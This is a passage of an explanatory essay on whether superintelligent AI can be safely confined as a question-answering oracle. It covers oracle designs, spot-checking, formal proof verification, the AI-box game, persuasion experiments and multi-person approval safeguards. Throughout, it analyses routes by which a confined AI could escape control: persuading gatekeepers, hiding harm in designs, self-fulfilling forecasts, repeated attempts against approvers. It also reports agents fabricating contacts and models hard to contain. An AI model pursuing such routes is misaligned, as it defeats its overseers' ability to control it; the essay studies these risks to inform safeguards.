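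Petrov's verdict, attack or no attack, was one bit of information, but few single bits can have had a greater potential effect. Russia Matters quotes a Stanford professor's estimate that a nuclear war could have killed roughly a hundred million people on its first day. It is uncertain whether the Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles on Petrov's word, and people often dispute how close such incidents came to war.

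That leverage came from the missiles, the plans for a counter-strike and the very short time for a decision. One bit can only select between two outcomes that people have already prepared, so it can start a catastrophe only where the means already exist and a person or machine will act on the signal. Describing a weapon that nobody has invented would take far more than one bit. This is an important limit on the pessimistic argument, but it offers little reassurance while nuclear weapons exist.

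The system must also control the right bit. Suppose a software project involves 1,024 minor choices, and one of them, between two equally reputable programs, determines whether intruders can get in. A system that can change any one choice needs ten bits to identify the one that matters. If the project's managers ask it which of those two programs to use, they have already identified the choice, and the system needs only one bit to answer.

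Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm. His superiors had told him that a real American attack would be massive, and his screens showed only five missiles. Ground radar, which Physics Today describes as more reliable than the satellites, showed nothing unusual, and this evidence was valuable because the radar did not depend on the satellites. If Oko had reported only "attack", without the number of missiles, Petrov would have lost the first reason for doubt. Narrowing a channel can therefore make a false message harder to recognize by removing details that might expose it.

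A short output may also matter because it opens a wider channel. A random 50-bit password has about one chance in 1.1 quadrillion of being guessed on a given try, but someone who knows it can send a million bits through the connection it protects. A gatekeeper's one-bit decision to lift a system's restrictions has the same effect, although getting that decision might take a great deal of persuasion. An assessment of a system that is limited only at the start should therefore consider what its first output could enable it to do later, as well as the harm that output could do directly.

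### One bit for each of a billion users

A system that chooses a separate bit for each of a billion users sends a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in a single round. If it sends everyone the same bit, it makes only one binary choice, but a billion people may act on it.

A navigation app might tell each driver to turn left or right at a fork. Any driver can see that either instruction is harmless by itself. But if the app sends everyone left within the same quarter of an hour, the cars may block a bridge that ambulances need. Approving "left" and "right" in advance would not prevent this, because the danger comes from the pattern of instructions. For a thousand drivers there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 302 digits. The operator could prevent the jam without examining each pattern by limiting how many cars the app sends each way. Such a limit requires someone who can see the total, which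 no individual driver can.

### Could yes/no answers spell out a harmful plan?

A proof sketch posted on an online forum applies the same idea to a single oracle. It responds to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which found considerable difficulties in controlling even an oracle. The sketch concerns a still weaker oracle, a superintelligence that has its own goal but can answer only yes or no. The argument has five steps.

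1. The oracle answers correctly until people trust it.
2. It works out the best procedure for achieving its goal.
3. Any finite procedure can take the form of a finite string of zeros and ones.
4. People can recover any such string by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on.
5. They carry out the procedure because they trust the oracle and cannot see where the steps lead.

The third and fourth steps are correct. A plan of 3,000 typed characters takes 24,000 bits, so people asking one yes/no question every ten seconds would have it in just under three days. With no limit on the number of questions, yes/no answers can convey anything that written text can.

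The fifth step does not follow, and the fourth shows only what people *could* do. One commenter objected that it is hard to see why anyone would ask for even the first bit of the oracle's plan. They would have to choose a code, record the answers and decode them, and they could then refuse to carry out the written plan. A plan they couldn't understand might still mislead them, as in the Alice case, but a plan in ordinary prose would be just as dangerous. Another commenter noted that a malicious person might willingly ask for a harmful program bit by bit. The yes/no format would give little protection against that, but a strict limit on the number of questions would help.

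The argument is more plausible if the output doesn't have to spell out how to cause the damage. People might ask an oracle which of two policies is safer, act on the answer and use it to choose their next question. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice proposes asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI systems, and Bob objects that the answer could steer the future towards a hostile one. In such exchanges, each answer would have a large effect because people had chosen to ask about something important. The oracle would still have less freedom than the number of bits suggests. If people can check some of the answers, they might stop trusting it after false ones, so it would have to do most of its steering through answers they cannot check.

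A commenter on the proof sketch suggested fixing all the questions in advance, using several isolated oracles and showing no reaction to their answers. Fixing the questions makes them much easier to review. If each question can depend on earlier answers, a session of twenty questions with two possible answers each could require reviewing as many as 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 different questions, rather than twenty. The answers can still form 1,048,576 patterns, so people need to judge how they would respond to each pattern or check the answers separately. They also can't ask a follow-up question when an answer surprises them.

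## Can a system that only answers questions be both safe and useful?

People can approve a list of answers in advance only if somebody has already thought of every answer on it. But much of what they hope to get from a superintelligence, such as a new medicine or a better engine, would take a long answer that nobody had thought of. An oracle might be able to give such an answer, but whether people could use it safely depends mostly on whether they could check it.

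### The oracle proposal

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons for both halves of that verdict. Confinement is worth having because a system with access to factories would have many more ways to escape. A safe oracle is also easier to specify than a safe autonomous system. Libertarians and communists would disagree about what an autonomous system should do, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately, though they would probably disagree about which questions to ask it. But an oracle might talk its gatekeeper into releasing it, or hide something harmful in a brilliant design. Even without trickery, it could become so important to the economy that nobody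 would dare to switch it off.

The companion paper therefore adds other safeguards. Operators can reset the oracle after each run, which makes some long-term plans harder. They can put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie works only if all of them tell it. They can also check a random sample of the answers, provided they choose the sample after the oracle has answered, since an oracle that recognized a test question might answer it differently.

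The paper suggests that a thousand such checks would give a good estimate of an oracle's trustworthiness. That depends on how rare a dangerous lie is. If a fraction *f* of the answers are false, the chance that *k* random checks all find true answers is

(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *k* = 1,000, this is about 5% when *f* is 0.3%, so a thousand clean checks make it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the answers are false. But if an oracle lies once in a million answers, a thousand checks have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Sampling can therefore detect frequent lying, but it will probably miss a single lie saved for an important question. It also requires questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time.

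### Is a safe oracle useless?

In the Alice case from *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, the system becomes useful only when Alice carries out its instructions, and it is then no longer safe because it can act through her. Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that this argument depends on Alice being unable to check what the system tells her to do. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by an advanced alien race that has a strong motive to trick us. If Alice could establish that a design did what she wanted and nothing else, she could build only the good designs, and the system would have much less control over what she did.

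So the dilemma is only as strong as the premise about checking, and the premise is false for some very difficult work.

### Answers that a program can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Cornelißen observed in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had yet understood it.

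They could be confident without understanding the proof because they had checked a few much simpler things. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had already vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof ended in exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the steps. One took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, also an Anthropic product, but this matters little because dozens of other people compiled the proof and got the same file.

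The checkers themselves might have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI systems became very good at finding such faults during 2026, and that some people worried a system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this unasked. The response was to write a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false proof. The communities also ran their checks on an inert copy of the files, so that malicious code in the originals could not interfere.

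The Riemann proof is close to a real version of the proof-writing oracle in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The output was enormous, but nobody needed to trust the system that produced it, and people had to take only one bit from it, whether the checkers accepted or rejected the proof. Mathematicians will want to read the proof for its ideas, and the checkers do not test how it might affect a reader, though a proof is an awkward medium for influencing anyone.

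A proof checker can also correctly verify a statement that is not the one the reader cares about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, some of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a hurried reader who saw that it had passed could have wrongly concluded that the paper's main result had been checked.

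This problem is worse for software, where somebody has to decide what the program ought to do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use, and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points for tests and establish that the programs will not crash or misuse memory on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one kind of computer (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). But a program that never crashes can still send money to the wrong account. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, but they make a sound argument in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce,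 the hard part becomes choosing the model and the specification.

Finally, a correct answer may be harmful. Anyone can check a number's prime factors by multiplying them, but if the number protects somebody's messages, the factors let an eavesdropper read those messages. Mechanical checking protects people from deception by the oracle, but not from a person who asks it for something harmful.

### Medicines, machines and policies

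Most of the things people want from a superintelligence have no checker like Lean's. The table below compares several of them.

| Output | What people can check before using it | What they may learn only from use |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | Every step | Nothing about whether the theorem is true |
| A program | Whether it meets a written specification | Whether the specification left something out |
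| A machine design | Strength, heat and cost, by calculation and with a prototype | Wear over decades, and functions nobody looked for |
| A medicine | Its composition, and its effects on cells and animals | Its effects on patients, perhaps years later |
| A policy | Its wording and estimated cost | Most of its effects, because people adapt to it |

These differences are a matter of degree, which Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with alien machines obscures. Doctors can test a medicine without understanding it. In a clinical trial, they give it to some patients and not to others and compare what happens. They have used many medicines successfully before anyone knew how they worked. A trial would also catch most of an honest oracle's mistakes.

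A hostile oracle is a harder case. A two-year trial cannot detect harm that begins in the third year. An ordinary medicine would have such a delayed effect only by bad luck, but a hostile oracle could design one to have it. People can limit the damage by introducing the medicine slowly, so that a late effect appears in thousands of patients before billions have taken it. If the medicine is good, many people will die during the delay who could have been saved. But the delay could turn a potentially irreversible catastrophe into one that is terrible but recoverable, and Yudkowsky and Soares's short argument leaves out this option.

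Slow introduction does not work for everything. A government in a crisis may have to adopt a policy for the whole country at once, with no comparison group. The design of a new AI system is probably the most worrying case. A program can check that the code runs without crashing, but nobody knows how to write "has acceptable goals" as a specification, and a system with bad goals might behave well throughout its trial.

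### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an honest forecast can alter the outcome it predicts when people read it, so being able to wait and see whether it comes true doesn't make it harmless. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with enough freedom in how it phrases an answer may pick a phrasing that makes the answer come true. People who ask the paper's example question, about future risks, instead want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

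Suppose a bank's chance of failing depends on an oracle's published forecast. If the forecast is 5%, customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If the forecast is 95%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance really is 95%. Either forecast would be accurate because of how customers react to it.

Now suppose the oracle's reward depends on its squared error, (*X* − *q*)², where *q* is the forecast and *X* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When the true chance of failure is *f*, the expected error is

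(*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

The term (*q* − *f*)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance, and it is zero for both forecasts. The term *f*(1 − *f*) measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 at both 5% and 95%. Scoring the oracle on accuracy alone therefore does not favor the forecast that the bank will probably survive.

With slightly different numbers, the more accurate forecast would be the one that ruins the bank. If the two consistent forecasts were a 10% and a 99% chance of failure, their expected errors would be 0.09 and 0.0099. The oracle's expected error would be about nine times smaller if it announced the failure, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than a probable survival. It would need no ill will towards the bank to do this, and its record would look excellent to anyone who checked it later.

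The oracle that can only choose from a short list has the same problem. If it names the share that will do best next week, investors may buy that share and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer does not change when the oracle gives it. In their view, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

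### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design removes the incentive to steer events through forecasts. They call it the counterfactual oracle, and it works like this:

1. The oracle answers a question about something that people can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
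4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for stating the expected value. The oracle does best by answering as if nobody will read what it writes. A clever message that persuaded people to release it would earn nothing, since they could read the message only when the reward was already zero. In the bank example, the oracle would report the chance of failure if no forecast appeared. If that were 8%, it would answer 8%, whatever customers might do on reading it.

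Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The network learned only from erased answers, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions remained too low because they estimated profits as if no prediction had been published. This limitation is reasonable for a bank forecast, but it makes the oracle less useful when people want to know what will happen after they have read the answer.

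The restrictions on questions are more serious. An automated system must be able to score the answer without anyone reading it, and that system must be impossible to manipulate. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people do not have to give up real answers.

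Even if all of this works, it removes only the oracle's incentive to manipulate people. The oracle can still give a true answer that is dangerous to know, or a wrong answer that people act on.

### Low impact, except for the message

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried a broader approach, in which a system does its task while changing little else. They give it the goal of maximizing

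*U* = *u* − μ*R*,

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. Like the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues, *R* needs a baseline, and here it is a world in which nobody managed to switch the system on. One version of *R* uses millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. The system pays a penalty if its being on changes their probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein's hope is that a system could not take over the world without disturbing some of them.

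Choosing μ, the weight on the penalty for changing the world, is difficult. With a very large μ the system does nothing, and people might lower μ gradually until the system does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the system could go straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. Any useful answer also changes the world, so a strict penalty would forbid it.

Their simplest remedy is to exempt the system's message from the penalty. They admit that this "does not make the message O itself safe" and only confines the danger to the message. This helps substantially if the system might otherwise tamper with its computer or reach the outside world by some overlooked route. It does not help Alice, because she acts on the message.

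They also suggest exempting only a successful result that people could have reached by luck. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand shares and its advice turns out to be the best. A random pick would have had a one in a thousand chance of doing as well. The penalty then keeps the world close to one in which somebody made that pick by luck. This restricts the message much more. It might work well for choosing between research projects, but not for a technology that no human could invent, because people have almost no chance of arriving at one by luck.

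One proposal is to split the answer between two systems. To aim a laser at an asteroid and deflect it, one system computes the horizontal coordinate and the other computes the vertical one, each assuming that the other system is switched off. Under that assumption, neither coordinate would have any effect, because the laser would miss without the other. But people can combine the two coordinates to hit the asteroid and save the Earth. The arrangement fails if the systems can observe each other. It also requires people to know in advance that an asteroid is coming and that two coordinates are all they need.

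### Does answering questions require goals?

All these designs assume that the oracle has goals, and aim to make those goals harmless. Another possibility is to build a system without goals. LessWrong's entry on oracles summarizes an argument by Yudkowsky that this is impossible for an intelligent system. Few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so some process must select the correct ones. Yudkowsky regards that process as having a goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so an oracle might conclude that it could answer better by turning everything around it into computers.

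A system's need to find true answers does not imply that it will seek more computing power. A pocket calculator selects one correct sum from many wrong ones without doing so. To seek computing power, a system must consider actions outside the calculation it is doing and choose them for their effects. Training might produce such a system, particularly if it rewards long chains of successful actions.

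Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, bases a proposal on this distinction. His "Scientist AI" would build theories that explain what people observe and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing any aim in the world. He hopes it could speed up research and also act as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that their proposed actions would cause harm.

The LessWrong entry mentions two older worries about pure predictors that also apply here: they may come to behave as if they had goals, and they can influence people through their predictions. A third worry is that people can supply the goals themselves by asking which action would best achieve some aim, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. A short program can run this loop, and the program and the system together are then an agent, even if the system alone is not. If training can produce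 the design Bengio proposes, it could reduce the danger of a system that deceives people for its own purposes, but it would still need restrictions on who may ask what. Bengio's case for the design is strongest when it acts as a guard, because it can then answer with a single probability, and a cautious operator can block the action whenever that probability is too high.

### Keeping strong models inside the company

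AI companies now face a practical version of this question. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One option under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

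An Anthropic spokesperson rightly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use reduces the number of people a system can reach, but those people build AI systems and may use it as an agent, with far more freedom than an oracle has. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

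A company could instead keep a model internal and release only its work, as some of Mills's sources favour. The Riemann proof reached the public in roughly this way. Outsiders never had access to the version of Claude that found it, but they could run the checkers themselves, so they did not need to trust Anthropic. For a medicine they would have to rely on trials, and for policy advice they would have little evidence beyond the assurances of the company and its system.

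## Could a system with only words get people to act for it?

A system that can only produce text might get help from people even if it could not manipulate anyone. People can act on text because somebody pays them, because following instructions is their job, or because they wrongly believe what they read. Those who worry about such systems usually picture a different case, in which the system persuades a gatekeeper to do something they had resolved to refuse.

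### The AI-box game

The picture of the gatekeeper who gives in owes much of its fame to a role-playing game that Yudkowsky first played in March 2002. It grew out of an argument about whether people could keep an advanced AI system in sealed hardware and communicate with it only by text. Yudkowsky played the AI system and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, in a private chat that had to last at least two hours. If Russell still refused to release the system at the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10. Russell released it. David McFadzean did the same in July, with $20 at stake. The players agreed to keep everything except the outcome secret. (Yudkowsky's accounts of the money differ. In a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* he recalls a gatekeeper who bet $20 against nothing, and paid.)

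After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for anyone who wanted to try. The player in the AI role may say anything, including lies, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper willingly lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words does not count, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.

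Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The known total for Yudkowsky is therefore three releases in five games. That fairly answers the claim that no words could ever change a gatekeeper's mind, but it is weak evidence of how often they would. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In fact they were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in the subject, and nobody else can read the conversations to find out why three of them gave in.

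Because people play both sides, the game makes persuasion harder than it would be for a real AI in some ways and easier in others. A superintelligence might argue far better than Yudkowsky, and it could make real offers. But a player who opens an imaginary box releases nothing, so they have far less to fear than a real gatekeeper would. The rules also take away some of a real gatekeeper's best defences. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. They may not consult friends, and if they test a supposed cure for cancer, the AI player decides the result. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game that the AI side lost, said they would answer a real system by thinking overnight and asking other clever people.

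Other players' results are just as mixed. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI system and one as the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers but left them for others to try.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

Controlled experiments are much better evidence, although they can only test systems that exist. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Those who talked to a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved almost 12 points further towards the position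 it argued for than people who had no such conversation. In a separate follow-up with GPT-4o, about 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month.

In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that trend continued through six more tenfold increases, it would add about 9.5 points, far short of control over somebody's mind. But extrapolating that far is risky. Hackenburg and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training, so size is not the main thing to watch. A superintelligence might also find approaches that no model in the experiments used.

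People lose nothing by changing their opinion on a survey, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with money at stake in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI system and might not be helpful.

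People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% of the time when human persuaders did. Some would have got the question wrong anyway, so neither figure measures the effect of persuasion alone, but comparing the two is fair. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, the figures were closer, at 89% for Claude and 85% for humans. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' did not. A system that had to mislead the same person many times might also lose influence over that person.

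Those human persuaders were ordinary participants from a survey website. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought more skilled persuaders and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Their elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues they expected to argue best and prepared in advance. The table shows how many points out of 100 each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

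| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after practice against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

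Much of this lead seems to come from how much the AI systems write and how fast. They answered with about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Such limits are easy to impose and could help protect a gatekeeper, but they only bring the system down to the level of some of the best debaters in the world.

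Unlike these participants, a gatekeeper would know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but this advantage may be small. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and their own participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The shift produced by the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' shift was too small to detect. This is a serious limitation for a political campaign. It would matter much less if a system needed only one irreversible decision from a gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper couldn't undo it after coming to regret it.

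### From an opinion to an act

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a conversation could get people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence. When the same people had another pound to give four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect.

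*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, tested whether talking to an AI system made people more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other. Across the models and instructions tested, the effect on signatures had almost no correlation with the effect on opinions. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it.

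That second finding suggests that a system looking for someone to act for it might do better with a person who already half agrees with it than with a determined opponent. An employee who already thinks the restrictions are excessive would be a poor choice to enforce them, however well they did on a test of resistance to argument.

Signing a petition is still very different from doing something dangerous. It takes a minute, breaks no rule and seems to harm nobody. Someone who released a dangerous system might lose their job or go to prison, and would often have time to reconsider and colleagues who might notice. None of these experiments measured anything comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they tested only acts that required fairly little of people, and that they paid participants to stay for the conversation.

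Averages can also understate the risk, because a system may need only one helper. Suppose researchers asked a thousand people to do something plainly dangerous and every one refused. As with the thousand spot checks of an oracle, the true rate of agreement could still be about 0.3%, which is 3,000 people among a million users. Most of them could do little harm, since few people have access to anything very dangerous. If one user in 10,000 had the necessary access, a million users would include 100 such people, and the expected number willing to help would be 0.3. For a chatbot with a billion users, it would be 300. For a system that talks to three carefully chosen people, the same rate of agreement would make a helper very unlikely.

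### People who have acted on AI output

On 31 October 2024, thousands of people gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. *Thousands go to fake AI-invented Dublin Halloween parade* (Walfisz, 2024) reports that a website that publishes AI-generated news had announced the parade that morning, and that TikTok users spread the announcement. The police asked everyone to go home, and the crowd stopped trams on two lines for half an hour.

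*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* uses the non-existent Dublin Halloween parade as an early example of an AI system coordinating people, but the parade is a poor example. In the Irish Post's *Website owner behind non-existent Dublin Halloween parade* (2024), the owner said that people had done most of the work and AI only "10 per cent or 20 per cent". He blamed a writer who had reused details from an earlier year. Whoever wrote it, the announcement had no resistance to overcome, because people like parades and had no reason to doubt this one. A false instruction to do something unpleasant or illegal would not have drawn as many people.

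A better example comes from San Francisco in June 2025. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four AI agents, with their own computers and internet access, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. Twenty-three people came, but the agents had needed a lot of help. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and all four spent four days looking for it while people told them it did not exist. The organisers eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park.

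Larissa Schiavo answered the agents' public request for someone to host the event. She writes in *Primary Hope* that she did it mainly out of curiosity, and also to show that people can respond kindly to a harmless request from an AI system. She knew the request came from AI agents. She admits she was briefly flattered to see that they had listed her as their main hope, but she kept her own judgement. When they proposed a second event with cake, she offered to buy supplies but expected to leave out anything absurd on their list. Agents that remembered more and made up less would have organised the event more smoothly, but Schiavo would have been no more willing to help them with something harmful.

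The response to the withdrawal of GPT-4o is more worrying, although the users involved did very little. OpenAI switched the model off partly to replace it with one that flattered people less often. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* recalls that many users demanded GPT-4o back, which surprised several OpenAI researchers, and argues that a system trying to win supporters could do much more. Complaining takes little effort, so this does not show that the users would have taken risks for GPT-4o. But they were complaining about a decision to switch a system off, and oversight depends on people being free to make such decisions. Enough attached users could make such decisions harder without breaking any rules.

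Some AI agents pay people to act for them. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents advertise physical jobs to people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* counted more than 11,000 advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to bring more.

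The number of advertisements is a poor measure of how much work people do. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 errand to a post office that attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. The company has since described larger projects on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, including a laundromat managed by AI. The beer delivery alone shows that an agent with money can get an ordinary errand done, and the person who delivered the beer needed to be persuaded only that the pay was real.

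These cases call for different precautions, as the table shows.

| Why the person acts | What the system needs | What would make harm less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Time with someone who might agree | Short conversations, careful choice of gatekeepers, second opinions |
| Payment | Money and a way to send it | Control of its accounts, and workers who ask what a job is for |
| Delegation | A role in which people follow its instructions | Checks by somebody who understands the work |
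| Misplaced trust | Readers who do not check | An independent source that can correct the error quickly |

Training gatekeepers to resist manipulation addresses only the cases in the first row. Alice belongs in the third row because her job is to build what the system tells her to build.

### Requiring several people to agree

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research institute, accept that a superintelligence might try to get round technical safeguards by persuading the people who operate them. But they argue that persuasion would be unreliable, and that a failed attempt may alert somebody. They also suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by dividing a secret among them. They present all this as a hypothesis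 that still needs testing.

Suppose the code that lifts a system's restrictions is 7314, and it is divided between two people. Ann gets a random number, say 2850, and Ben gets the difference between it and the code, 4464. They can recover the code by adding their numbers and keeping only the last four digits. Ann can't learn anything about the code from her number alone, because for every possible code there is a number Ben could hold that would produce it. Even if a system persuaded Ann to help, she could not give it the code.

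If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of agreeing to something they should refuse, the chance that all of them agree is

*pⁿ*.

If an AI has a 10% chance (*p*) of persuading each approver independently, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1%, a hundredth of its chance with one. If any two approvals are enough, so that one person can go on holiday, the chance is 2.8%. The result also depends heavily on *p*. If approvers have got into the habit of saying yes, *p* might be 50%, which gives a 12.5% chance of persuading all three. If a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone, with *p* at 99%, requiring all three approvals would stop it only 3% of the time. Evidence from existing systems is not enough to determine *p* for a superintelligence.

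A system may also be able to try more than once. Over *k* separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᵏ*.

With three approvers at 10% each, a thousand attempts bring the chance back up to 63%. The risk of detection matters most when the system needs this many attempts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading somebody to raise an alarm that ends the attempts. The system's chance of succeeding before an alarm is then only about 9%, however many times it tries. If the chance of an alarm is 10% per failed attempt, the chance of success falls to about 1%. So it is worth making it easy for approvers to report strange requests, and making sure that somebody will act on the reports.

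The calculation so far assumes that the approvers decide independently. If one argument works on all three or on none, the chance stays near 10%, and the second and third approvers add nothing. Real groups probably fall somewhere between. Suppose that in a fraction *s* of cases all the approvers react alike, and that otherwise they decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is

*sp* + (1 − *s*)*pⁿ*.

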